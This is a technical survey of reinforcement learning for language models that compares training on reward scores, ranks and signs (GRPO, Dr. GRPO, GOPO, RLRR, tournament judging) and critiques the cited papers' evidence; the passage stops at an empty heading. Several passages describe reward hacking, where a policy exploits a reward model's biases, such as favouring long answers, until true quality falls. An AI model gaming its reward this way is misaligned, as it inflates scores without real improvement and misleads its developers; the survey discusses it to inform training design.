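# Training language models on reward rankings instead of reward scores

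## Scores, ranks and signs as training signals

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers adjust a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model writes several responses to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the model's parameters are updated to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The evaluator can be a person, another language model acting as a judge, or an automatic check, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known one. Often it is a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between pairs of responses and outputs a number for any response.

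No evaluator measures the quality of an essay or a piece of advice exactly. An unusually high score may reflect an excellent response or an evaluator's mistake. Researchers therefore disagree about how much of the score's information to use in training. A cardinal signal is a reward whose size matters, so a gap of 2 counts twice as much as a gap of 1. An ordinal signal shows which response is better, but not by how much. A sign-only signal shows only whether a response is better or worse than some baseline.

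### From a score to an update

Papers on the subject call the language model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution π(y | x) over the responses y that it might write to a prompt x. Training tries to raise the expected score of those responses, and the policy gradient is the rule for doing so. After sampling G responses, the trainer moves the parameters in the direction

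g = (1/G) · Σ Aᵢ · ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes response i more likely, and Aᵢ is the response's advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability. An advantage of 2 has twice the effect on the update of an advantage of 1, and a negative advantage makes the response less likely. The dispute is entirely about which number to use for Aᵢ.

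Training on raw scores works on average, but the updates are very noisy, as Lambert (2025) explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If all scores lie between 100 and 101, for example, every sampled response gets a push of about 100, so the update depends much more on which responses happened to be sampled than on the differences between their scores. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score, reduces this noise. It leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged because probabilities must sum to one, so an equal push on every possible response cancels out.

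Older methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) dropped that network in *DeepSeekMath*. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one and compares each score with a baseline computed from the group. They sampled 64 responses per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are now common.

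Two mechanisms limit how much the policy can change. The first is a clip on the change in probability. When the trainer takes several steps on the same batch, it stops pushing a response's probability up or down once that probability has risen or fallen by more than a set fraction since sampling. The clip does nothing on the first step, when the probability has not yet changed, so it does not protect the policy from one very large advantage. It had no effect in Shao and colleagues' own run, which made a single update per batch.

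The other brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of the reference model, the model as it stood before this stage of training. The trainer then maximizes

expected score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians that is also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the policy that solves this problem exactly: it multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by exp(r/β), where r is the score, and then normalizes. With β = 1, a score gap of 1 between two responses multiplies their relative odds by about 2.7; a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. In this objective the size of a score has a precise job. It sets how far the policy should depart from where it began, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

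GRPO puts the KL term in the loss rather than the reward, so the term does not enter the advantage. Many recipes now leave it out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near text on which a reward model is accurate, whereas a rule that checks a final answer does not lose accuracy as the text changes.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

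People are inconsistent when they grade responses on an absolute scale, and writing an ideal response is slow. Choosing the better of two responses is easier. In a running example from Liu, Shi and Sun, a person asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, and another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and notes that the information may be out of date. The person prefers the second answer, and the record stores that preference without a score.

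To get numbers out of such records, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score r, and makes the chance of a preference a logistic function of the gap between two scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the score. The gap between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73 per cent, 2 means 88 per cent and 4 means 98 per cent. For each recorded pair, training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the choice the person made.

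The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two responses' scores. Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to one prompt changes no predicted preference, so comparisons cannot fix that constant, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Comparisons do fix the scale, because doubling all scores would change the predictions, for example from 73 per cent to 88 per cent. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, a model trained on comparisons therefore contains more than an order, since the size of a gap indicates how often people would prefer the higher-scored response.

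Liu, Shi and Sun show that a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds little information about the scores. By their formula, a pair with a score gap of 4 contributes about a fourteenth as much information as an even pair. Comparisons therefore provide the least information about large gaps, which have the largest effect on a cardinal update.

The free constant can also be meaningful in practice. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30 per cent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average for its prompt, estimated on separate responses. The subtraction left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but it made the kept responses less helpful for all six reward models in the main test, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the models had learned from ratings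 of single responses, which do carry information about the overall level of a prompt's scores. The other three had learned only from comparisons, but their selections still lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, so they had evidently learned something about that level even though their training did not require it. GRPO cannot use this information because it compares responses to one prompt at a time.

### How much GRPO already throws away

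Write r₁ to r_G for the scores in a group. GRPO sets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the group's mean. Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

(It also stops dividing by the length of each response, which corrects a different bias.) They object that dividing by the spread of the scores gives extra weight to questions on which the scores hardly vary, because a small denominator inflates the advantages. When answers are marked right or wrong, these are the questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate from the solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems that the division raises such problems' share of the gradient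 from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. Lambert sees a drawback in removing it, since the model may learn most from a question that only one response in the group gets right.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, a group with scores 1, 2 and 3 receives the same advantages as a group with scores 10, 20 and 30 or one with scores 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03. GRPO therefore already discards the scale of each prompt's scores and keeps their relative spacing within the group. Switching from GRPO to ranks loses only that spacing.

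In a group of two, the better response gets +1 and the worse one −1 whatever the gap between their rewards, so using ranks instead of scores loses no further information. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) derives a similar result for a question with two possible answers and a very large group. The advantage then depends on how often the policy gives each answer and on the sign of the reward gap, but not on the gap's size. Losing this information can matter. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) considers a reward that multiplies quality by a bonus for being different from the other responses. With two responses the bonus is the same for both, so two different good answers get zero advantage, just as two copies of one good answer do.

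The table lists the possible signals by how much of the information in the scores they keep, from most to least. An increasing transformation is any change to the scores that preserves their order, such as taking logarithms.

| Signal | What it keeps | Changes to a group's scores that leave it unaffected |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | Level, scale and spacing | None |
| Centred score (Dr. GRPO) | Scale and spacing | Adding a constant |
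| Standardized score (GRPO) | Spacing | Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number |
| Bounded score | Size up to a limit | Movement of a score that stays beyond the limit |
| Rank | Order | Any strictly increasing transformation |
| Sign | Side of the baseline | With the median as baseline, any strictly increasing transformation; with the mean, only adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number |

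Shifting or rescaling the scores also leaves bounded scores unchanged if the trainer applies the bound after standardizing. The entry for signs has two parts because an increasing transformation can change which side of the mean a score is on, but never which side of the median.

### One group of eight

An example group of eight responses has scores 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 9.0. The mean is 2.26, the median is 1.35 and the population standard deviation (dividing by G) is 2.55. For ranks, the table uses GOPO's evenly spaced values from −2 to 2. GOPO is a rank-based variant of GRPO by Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026).

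| Score | Dr. GRPO | GRPO | Even ranks | Sign, mean baseline | Sign, median baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −1.26 | −0.49 | −2.00 | − | − |
| 1.1 | −1.16 | −0.46 | −1.43 | − | − |
| 1.2 | −1.06 | −0.42 | −0.86 | − | − |
| 1.3 | −0.96 | −0.38 | −0.29 | − | − |
| 1.4 | −0.86 | −0.34 | 0.29 | − | + |
| 1.5 | −0.76 | −0.30 | 0.86 | − | + |
| 1.6 | −0.66 | −0.26 | 1.43 | − | + |
| 9.0 | 6.74 | 2.64 | 2.00 | + | + |

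GRPO puts all its upward push on the response scored 9.0. Ranks give that response 44 per cent and share the rest among the next three. Standardization does limit the effect of extreme scores on GRPO. In a group of eight, no standardized score can exceed the square root of 7, about 2.65, and the top response is already close to that limit. If the evaluator had returned 90 instead of 9.0, the GRPO advantage would barely have changed, while the Dr. GRPO advantage would have risen from 6.74 to 77.6.

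Suppose first that the 9.0 is an error and a sound evaluator would have given 0.9, placing the response last. Under GRPO, the mistake raises that response's advantage from −1.53 to 2.64. It also lowers the advantage of the response with 1.6, truly the best of the eight, from 1.53 to −0.26, so the update makes that response less likely. Under ranks, the bad response still moves from last place to first. No transformation of scores can correct a wrong order, and Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *GRRM*, a paper on machine translation, that any such inversion misleads the update. But ranks keep the harm to the other responses small. The response with 1.6 drops one place, which lowers its value from 2 to 1.43, and the policy still learns to prefer it to the response with 1.0.

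The error changes the signs of four good responses from plus to minus when the baseline is the mean, but only one, the response with 1.3, when it is the median. *MC-GRPO* (2026) proposes the median because a mean over few responses can give an advantage the wrong sign. Its method still keeps the distances from the median as well as the signs.

Now suppose the 9.0 is correct, so one response succeeds and the other seven fail in slightly different ways. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 7.4 between the best response and the runner-up gives the best one odds of about 1,600 to 1, while a gap of 0.1 between two failures gives the better one only a 52.5 per cent chance of being preferred. GRPO therefore pushes strongly towards the success and mildly, almost uniformly, away from the failures. Training on ranks instead treats every step as equal, so it raises the probability of three failures,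 which together receive more upward push (2.57) than the success (2.00).

Which treatment is better depends on how often an evaluator's outliers are mistakes. This can't be determined from the group's numbers alone, because they are the same in both readings.

### Ties and pass-or-fail rewards

Responses that tie on score get equal advantages under GRPO. Ranking needs a rule for ties, because evenly spaced places require an order. The trainer can give tied responses the average of their places or break the tie at random. If all eight responses tie, a random order spreads their advantages from −2 to 2, and the policy takes a full-sized step in a direction set by chance.

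*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes that GRPO's advantage is undefined when every response in a group gets the same reward, because the standard deviation is zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator makes every advantage zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. Ties occur even with evaluators that could in principle make fine distinctions. Yang and colleagues found that language models grading translations one at a time often give several of them the same top mark despite clear differences in quality. Converting those marks to ranks cannot recover the differences. Showing Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole group at once raised the share of pairs it ordered correctly from 56 to 70 per cent on average across their external tests.

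Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check and usually take only the values 1 and 0, so ties are normal. If k of the G responses are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of √((G − k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G − k)). With one right answer in eight, these are 2.65 and −0.38; with four, they are 1 and −1. Bay and Yearick estimate that on their mathematics problems 44 per cent of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong, and so yield no update.

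Such rewards contain little information about magnitude for ranking to discard. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, GRPO and Dr. GRPO move the policy in the same direction, away from the wrong answers and towards the right ones, and differ only in step size. Ranks with averaged ties also move it in that direction. A short calculation shows that their advantages equal Dr. GRPO's multiplied by a constant, which is 16/7 for a group of eight. Switching from GRPO to ranks would therefore change only how much weight each question gets. The choice between scores and ranks matters much more when scores take many values, which in practice means scores from reward models and judges of open-ended work.

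### Three outcomes and three positions

Advocates on every side cite the dangers of an imperfect evaluator, but they often mean different dangers. Training is unstable when updates vary widely in size, the score jumps or collapses, or two runs that differ only in their random seed end far apart. Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities that the training did not target, as when a model gets worse at coding after training on summaries. A large KL divergence from the reference model can be a sign of forgetting, but a policy can move far from that model without losing anything useful. Exploitation, or reward hacking, occurs when the evaluator's score rises while true quality stays flat or falls.

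Training instability, reward exploitation and forgetting can occur independently. A run may be smooth while the policy exploits a reward model's bias toward long answers a little more at each step, and a policy trained in mathematics with an entirely accurate checker may still forget how to write code. Evidence that a signal makes training steadier therefore doesn't show that it reduces exploitation or forgetting.

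Those who favour ranks argue that evaluators can judge which response is better much more reliably than by how much, so the update should use only the order. Those who favour scores reply that the gaps between them, though noisy, distinguish differences that matter from those that don't, while evenly spaced ranks treat both the same. A middle position keeps the size of the scores but caps or coarsens it so that one extreme value cannot dominate the group.

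## The case for training on ranks alone

Advocates of ranks argue that score gaps are unreliable because of how reward models are trained. Choi and colleagues, at Cornell Tech and Columbia University, argue that training on comparisons teaches a model to order responses much better than to measure the distance between them. They describe score magnitudes as noisy, poorly calibrated and sensitive to shifts in the kind of text being scored, and they built group ordinal policy optimization (GOPO) to train without them.

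Most earlier research on learning from preferences inferred a hidden reward function from comparisons and then optimized it, which reintroduced a reward scale. Work on dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won, did not use one. GOPO applies the same principle of learning without a reward scale to language models.

Why should size be less reliable than order? Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, give a mechanical reason. For each recorded pair, training a reward model on the Bradley–Terry formula minimizes

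log(1 + exp(−δ))

where δ is the margin by which the preferred response outscores the other. The slope of this loss is σ(δ) − 1, with σ the logistic function, and it is negative for every finite δ. Training can therefore always lower the loss a little more by widening the gap, even when the model already orders the pair correctly. The size of a large gap then depends partly on how long training went on.

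This works best for pairs that nobody disputes. If only a share p of people prefer the first response, the slope of the average loss becomes σ(δ) − p, and the gap δ settles where the predicted probability σ(δ) equals p. For p = 0.75, the gap is about 1.1. But preference datasets often record only one choice per pair, so the reward model has to infer the rate of disagreement from other, similar pairs. Neither paper checks whether the gaps in its reward models match the rates at which people agree.

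Both papers also say that current methods rely on "absolute" rewards. But GRPO keeps only the spacing between a group's scores, so their argument has to be about that spacing.

### How GOPO turns scores into updates

GOPO changes one step of GRPO. Once the reward model has scored a group, the trainer sorts the scores and gives the response with rank ρ, counting the best as 1, the advantage

A = 2 − (ρ − 1) · 4/(G − 1)

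Neighbouring ranks differ in advantage by 4/(G − 1), or 0.57 in a group of eight. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, and the clip and KL penalty are the same as in GRPO. Choi and colleagues chose the limits of −2 and 2 to match two standard deviations of a standardized score. *G3PO* (2026) has since adopted the formula for reward models trained on preferences, with the same rationale.

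Choi and colleagues see the even spacing of ranks as a way to use score differences that are "small but reliable". When the difference is smallest, though, the reward model predicts that either response is about equally likely to be preferred.

Ranks also change the size of the update. The advantages average zero, so their mean square equals their variance, which is the squared spacing times the variance of the whole numbers from 0 to G − 1. That second variance is (G² − 1)/12, so

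mean of A² = (4/(G − 1))² · (G² − 1)/12 = 4(G + 1) / (3(G − 1))

GOPO's mean squared advantage is 4 for a group of two, 1.71 for a group of eight and 1.51 for a group of sixteen, and it falls towards 4/3 as groups grow. Under GRPO it is exactly 1 unless all the scores are tied, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. GOPO's advantages are therefore always larger than GRPO's by this measure, but multiplying GRPO's advantages by 1.31 would give the same increase at G = 8 without any ranking.

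### Two theorems about the gradient

The first theorem in the GOPO paper concerns noise. The update is the average of Aᵢ · Xᵢ over the group, where Xᵢ is the direction that makes response i more likely. Hold the advantages fixed, and suppose that the remaining variation in the Xᵢ is uncorrelated between responses and has variance s². The expected squared size of the noise in the update is then

(s²/G) · mean of A²

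With eight responses, GOPO's updates therefore have 1.71 times as much noise variance as GRPO's. Choi and colleagues connect larger gradients to faster movement away from the reference model, and that movement to faster learning, and they don't present the extra variance as a defect. But they also say that ranks make learning more stable, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem showing that ranks produce noisier updates at the group size they use.

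The paper's stability argument concerns large groups. If no Xᵢ is longer than some constant C, GOPO's gradient cannot exceed 2C at any group size G, because no advantage exceeds 2. GRPO's largest advantage can grow with G, roughly like √(log G) when the standardized scores have thin tails, and the second theorem gives an upper bound on GRPO's gradient that grows at the same rate. The paper concludes that GRPO's gradient itself tends to grow with G.

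That conclusion doesn't follow. A growing upper bound is compatible with a gradient that stays put, and the paper's own lemma leads to a tighter bound. The average of Aᵢ · Xᵢ cannot be longer than C times the mean absolute advantage, and the mean absolute advantage cannot exceed the square root of the mean square, which is 1 for GRPO. GRPO's gradient therefore never exceeds C, whatever the group size. (The same calculation brings GOPO's limit at G = 8 down from 2C to 1.14C, still above GRPO's.)

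Ranks limit how much one response can influence training. Its advantage can't exceed 2 under GOPO at any group size, whereas GRPO's limit is √(G − 1) for a group of G responses, or 7.9 for a group of 64.

### GOPO against GRPO

Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 128 prompts with 8 responses each. The tasks were summarization, chat and instruction following, and the evaluators were two public reward models trained on preferences. The smallest model trained for 500 steps. The larger ones trained until their GOPO version reached the same KL divergence from the reference model as the smallest model had at step 500, which took about half as many steps.

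For summarization and chat, OpenAI's GPT-5 compared a GOPO response with a GRPO response from the same training step. It picked a winner on each of five criteria (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity), and the response that won a majority of them won the comparison. The table condenses the paper's 168 win rates, which cover 8 or 10 checkpoints and three sampling temperatures.

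| Model and task | Mean win rate for GOPO | Range | Figures below 0.5 | Step at which GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, summarization | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0 of 30 | 250 of 500 |
| 1.7B, chat | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 | 8 of 30 | Not reported |
| 4B, summarization | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 5 of 30 | 125 of about 250 |
| 4B, chat | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 | 4 of 30 | 175 of about 250 |
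| 8B, summarization | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0 of 24 | 100 of 200 |
| 8B, chat | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 | 5 of 24 | 125 of 200 |

GOPO wins more often than it loses. Its margin is clear on summarization with the smallest and largest models, but very small on chat with the smallest. Of the 22 win rates below 0.5, 17 come from chat and five from the last three checkpoints of the 4B summarization run, where GOPO's average falls to 0.50 from 0.57 at the start. The tables therefore do not support the paper's claim that a GOPO policy is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops.

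More strikingly, GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in half the steps on summarization and in roughly two thirds of the steps on chat. GPT-5 rated those early GOPO policies about equal to the final GRPO policies, with win rates from 0.50 to 0.53. The smallest model also reached higher scores at earlier checkpoints under GOPO on instruction following, which was tested with a program that checks explicit constraints such as a ban on commas.

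The validation reward comes from the same reward model used in training, though on fresh prompts. A method that takes larger steps would be expected to raise this reward faster, and in the summarization runs GOPO's policy moves away from the reference model faster than GRPO's at every size. At the same training step, the two policies have therefore drifted different distances from the reference model. A comparison at equal KL divergence, or against a GRPO run with enlarged advantages, would separate the effect of using ranks from the effect of larger steps, but the paper contains neither. Its confidence intervals come from sampling responses repeatedly, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

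Choi and colleagues did not test two of the dangers that motivate the debate. Their runs are short, and none continues until the reward model's score and the quality of the responses visibly diverge, so they cannot show whether training on ranks delays that divergence. They also did not test whether the trained models kept abilities they already had, such as mathematics or coding.

### Judging responses side by side

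GOPO ranks responses by sorting the scores a reward model gave each one separately. If evaluators are better at ordering responses than at scoring them, it seems natural to go further and have the evaluator compare the responses directly. That would affect how accurate the ranking is, whereas GOPO changes how the trainer uses the ranking. Testing both changes only in combination wouldn't show which one helped.

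The translation experiments in *GRRM* isolate the first change. Besides Gemini 2.5 Pro, *GRRM* tested DeepSeek-R1, which ordered 52 per cent of pairs correctly when it graded translations separately and 68 per cent when it received the group together. The difference was largest on a set full of idioms and slang, where the task was to prefer an expert's translation to a machine's. Gemini's accuracy rose from 51 to 89 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's from 47 to 82.

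Those two models are general-purpose judges that write out a grade. Ordinary reward models, the kind for which Choi and colleagues designed GOPO, gain much less from seeing responses together. Yang and colleagues trained two evaluators from the same 7-billion-parameter base on the same annotated translations. One, a Bradley–Terry model, scores each translation alone. The other, GRRM, reads the whole group and writes an analysis before ranking it. GRRM was more accurate overall, at 64.4 per cent against 62.1, but its lead came entirely from the idiom set, where it scored 74 against 59. On the other five test sets, GRRM averaged 62.5 and the Bradley–Terry model 62.8. Training on comparisons apparently teaches a scoring model much of what a judge otherwise gets from seeing the responses together.

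Even so, the choice of evaluator mattered a great deal in training. On hard English-to-Chinese translation, a policy trained with GRRM scored 84.4 with a separate judge, up from 74.3 before training. A policy trained with the Bradley–Terry model scored 66.9 and began answering in English when asked for other languages. Both runs used plain GRPO on the evaluator's scores, so the improvement came from the judging and not from discarding magnitudes. One weakness of relative judging, Yang and colleagues point out, is that it still rewards the least bad translation when every translation in a group is poor.

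Other results on accuracy are mixed. In *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025), a pairwise reward model beat a pointwise one on data like its training data and on unfamiliar data, but only matched it on RewardBench, a public test of reward models. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), separate scores did better on one dataset. Sorting by scores from a small judge correctly ordered 92 per cent of pairs, while an existing 8-billion-parameter comparison model correctly ordered 58 per cent of those on which it returned a readable verdict. The comparison model was adapted to a task it wasn't built for, so this result is weak evidence about comparison in general, though it does show that a comparison format can't make up for a poor match between evaluator and task.

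### A reward model that returns an order

Niu and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with relative rewards (RLRR), changes both the evaluator and how the trainer uses it. Their ranking reward model takes four responses at once and predicts which of the 24 possible orders is correct. It ranks a group of eight in two batches of four, so a response's place depends partly on which three others are in its batch.

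For open-ended work, the trainer converts rank r among r_max places into a reward of (r_max − r)/(r_max − 1), evenly spaced from 1 to 0, and then applies GRPO's usual normalization. With the standard division by the standard deviation, the resulting advantages are evenly spaced, like GOPO's, but have a mean square of 1, so the top response in a group of eight gets 1.53 instead of 2. This makes RLRR a better test of the effect of ranking, because switching to ranks no longer also makes the advantages larger.

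The cleanest comparison used Qwen3-1.7B on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks scored out of 100. Niu and colleagues kept each of two public reward models fixed and replaced its scores with ranks. Results rose from 72.9 to 73.6 with one and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. Switching to the ranking reward model raised the result to 81.3. Discarding the gaps between scores therefore added about one point, and changing the reward model added about seven more. The larger gain may not be due to the ranking format, since the new model was also trained on data built for the purpose. Those data still depended largely on a scoring model. For responses that were equally correct, Niu and colleagues mostly took the order from an ordinary reward model's scores, and they asked a stronger language model when those scores contradicted the known answers.

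RLRR has a second version for mathematics and logic, where a program can check the answer. This version is meant to learn from groups of answers that are all right or all wrong, from which GRPO learns nothing. It keeps the checker's 1 or 0 and adds a bonus of at most 0.1 based on rank, so a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. Among right answers, shorter ones rank higher. The method also clips advantages so that a right answer gets at most a negligible negative advantage when the rest of its group did better. Across eight mathematics benchmarks, this version beat GRPO by 2 points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 3 points with an 8-billion-parameter model.

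Little of that gain seems to depend on good rankings. In a follow-up test on four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3 per cent and RLRR 38.0. When Niu and colleagues randomly shuffled the ranking of equally correct answers, RLRR still averaged 37.5. They credit the rule that correct answers rank above wrong ones, but GRPO also favours correct answers, so the source of the improvement is unclear. RLRR's advantage disappeared with larger groups. At sixteen responses per prompt, both methods averaged 55.4 on the eight benchmarks. Larger groups are less often all correct or all wrong, which leaves less for the ranking to add.

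### Tournaments

An evaluator that compares two responses at a time needs a way to turn its verdicts into a ranking of the whole group. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses competition formats from sport to address a problem it calls discriminative collapse. As a policy improves, its responses become more alike, and a judge that grades them separately may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. In the paper's tests, a judge graded the same responses several times, and its scores varied about as much between repetitions as between responses. GRPO then divides by a small standard deviation, which amplifies the noise until it affects training as much as real differences in quality would.

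Ranking the same noisy grades would not cure this, so the case for tournaments depends on the comparisons being more accurate than the grades.

ArenaRL's preferred format is a seeding phase followed by a knockout. The policy first writes one response by always choosing the most likely next token, and the judge compares every other response with it to decide the seeding. In the knockout, the strongest seed meets the weakest. A response's final rank depends on how far it gets, and its average score in earlier matches breaks ties. The judge evaluates each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for whichever response comes first. The trainer then converts the ranks into standardized advantages, as RLRR does.

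Zhang and colleagues compared five formats on travel-planning tasks with groups of eight. The model's win rate against a fixed set of reference answers was 16.4 per cent before reinforcement learning.

| Format | Comparisons for eight responses | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Each response against one anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
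| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout scored within half a point of comparing every pair, with half the computation. With groups of sixteen answers, it scored 41.8 per cent, while GRPO, which graded each answer separately, scored 16.4 per cent, no better than before training. The gap was wider on research tasks, where the knockout scored 64.3 per cent and GRPO 25.2 per cent, counting only valid answers.

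Comparison alone accounts for only part of these gaps. ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning, tool calls and answer, whereas GRPO's judge read only the answer. Qwen3-Max was both the judge in training and one of the two models that scored the final results, although the automatic verdicts agreed with human ones in 74 per cent of cases.

In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research reports. They kept the judge, data, number of responses and training steps the same, and changed only how they converted the judge's feedback into rewards. In their tournaments, the judge picks winners from groups of two or four responses, each win earns a point, and the points add up over one or more repetitions.

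After one pass through the data, models trained with five methods based on separate grades averaged 39.0 on a benchmark of research reports, with a best score of 42.8. The untrained model scored 32.1. Training on comparisons of all pairs gave 46.3, and the ten tournament variants averaged 47.1, ranging from 41.2 to 52.3. A judge not used in training also scored all pairs above every grade-based method, though only by 35.5 to 33.5 over the best of them. It scored the four tournament variants it assessed higher than all pairs.

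On the second pass, GDPO rose to 50.7, about the same as all pairs at 50.6. GDPO grades each response on several criteria and normalizes each criterion separately before combining them. Plain GRPO with a single overall grade fell to 32.1. Grading and normalizing the criteria separately therefore closed the gap with all pairs, but not with the best tournament, which scored 55.1. That tournament was the best of ten variants, each trained only once. With matches of two, going from three repetitions to four lowered the first-pass score by six points and raised the second-pass score by seven, which looks more like chance than an effect of the format.

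Comparing responses doesn't by itself produce an ordinal signal, either. If the judge is consistent, win rates over all pairs are evenly spaced ranks. But a single knockout tournament among eight responses gives 3 points to the winner, 2 to the other finalist, 1 to each losing semi-finalist and none to the remaining four, so it rewards the top heavily and ignores order at the bottom. *Think-RM* (2025) deliberately keeps magnitudes. It computes advantages directly from pairwise verdicts, weighting each verdict by the judge's stated strength of preference. If the verdict only names a winner, the weight is the inverse of the length of the judge's reasoning, on the assumption that longer reasoning means a closer call. The success of such methods is stronger evidence for relative judging than for discarding magnitudes.

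### The cost in evaluator calls

Scoring G responses separately takes G calls to the evaluator, while comparing all pairs takes G(G − 1)/2. Comparing all pairs therefore takes 6 calls instead of 4 for a group of four, 28 instead of 8 for a group of eight, and 120 instead of 16 for a group of sixteen. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of comparison calls. ArenaRL's seeded knockout needs 2G − 2 comparisons, so with both orders judged, a group of sixteen takes 60 calls instead of the 240 needed for all pairs.

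Comparing responses lengthens training by more than the number of calls suggests. In the *Tournament-GRPO* experiment, training took 11.5 hours with separate grades and 88.6 hours with all pairs. A three-repetition tournament used 21 calls per prompt and took 67.8 hours. A single tournament took 59.7 hours, although it used only 7 calls per prompt, compared with 8 for separate grades. Each tournament call contains at least two long reports, and each round has to wait for the one before, which probably accounts for much of the delay.

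Some developers have responded by scoring each response separately again. *IRPM* (2026) uses comparisons to train an evaluator that grades responses one at a time, to avoid the quadratic growth in computation during reinforcement learning. Another option is a ranking model that handles several responses in one pass. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps take 79 GPU-hours with their ranking model and 86 with a scoring model. GOPO only sorts scores the trainer already has, so it adds almost no computation.

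### Comparisons in the training of Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full training recipe that uses comparisons. Its developers used GRPO, with a language model judge comparing each response to an anchor response to the same prompt. The anchor always appeared in the same position within a group, so any bias toward the first or second position affected all the responses alike.

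They tried three kinds of reward. Scoring responses separately squeezed each group's scores into about a quarter of the available range, much as Zhang and colleagues found. Preference logits, which measure how strongly the judge favours one response, saturated, so responses that were barely better than the anchor, or no better, received almost the maximum reward. Plain verdicts worked best. Since the verdicts and the logits both came from comparisons, this is fairly direct support for the claim that which response an evaluator prefers can be more useful than how strongly it prefers it. If each verdict only names a winner, the signal is sign-only, with the anchor as the baseline. That is coarser than a ranking, because it can't separate two responses that both beat the anchor.

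Beam's rating in its developers' own head-to-head tests rose throughout the final run. With an earlier recipe, the rating had peaked and then collapsed as the policy exploited its reward model. The improvement wasn't due only to the judge's verdicts, since the developers also started reinforcement learning from a better checkpoint and penalised long answers, which the judge tended to favour.

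## The case for keeping magnitudes

Defenders of magnitudes object to recording only which response is better, because this gives the same credit to a response that removes a dangerous error as to one that reads slightly better. They accept that scores are noisy, but argue that training constantly trades one improvement against another and that a ranking contains no information about which matters more.

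### One medical error against two stylistic gains

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with two models and three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a critical error that model B makes. On the other two prompts, B's answers have slightly better spelling and style, so B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the medical error is worth 100 and each stylistic gain is worth 0.2, A is far better overall, by 100 to 0.4. If avoiding the error were worth only 0.1, B would be the better choice, yet each model would win the same comparisons as before.

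Their theorem generalizes this. A model is feasible if the network can represent it and it stays close enough to the starting model. No algorithm that learns only which of two responses is better can always select the most preferred feasible model, however many comparisons it gets.

The proof uses two feasible models that differ on two prompts, with the first model better on one prompt and the second better on the other. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They then prefer different models but produce identical comparison data. An algorithm that uses only this data makes the same choice for both developers, so it can't give each the model they prefer.

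The result doesn't depend on disagreement between people, since the algorithm has to serve only one developer at a time. But the theorem assumes that each comparison reflects the true preference with certainty. If people make errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of those errors contains information about magnitude. The theorem also proves only that any given algorithm fails for some preferences, not how common or severe those failures are.

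### When order is enough

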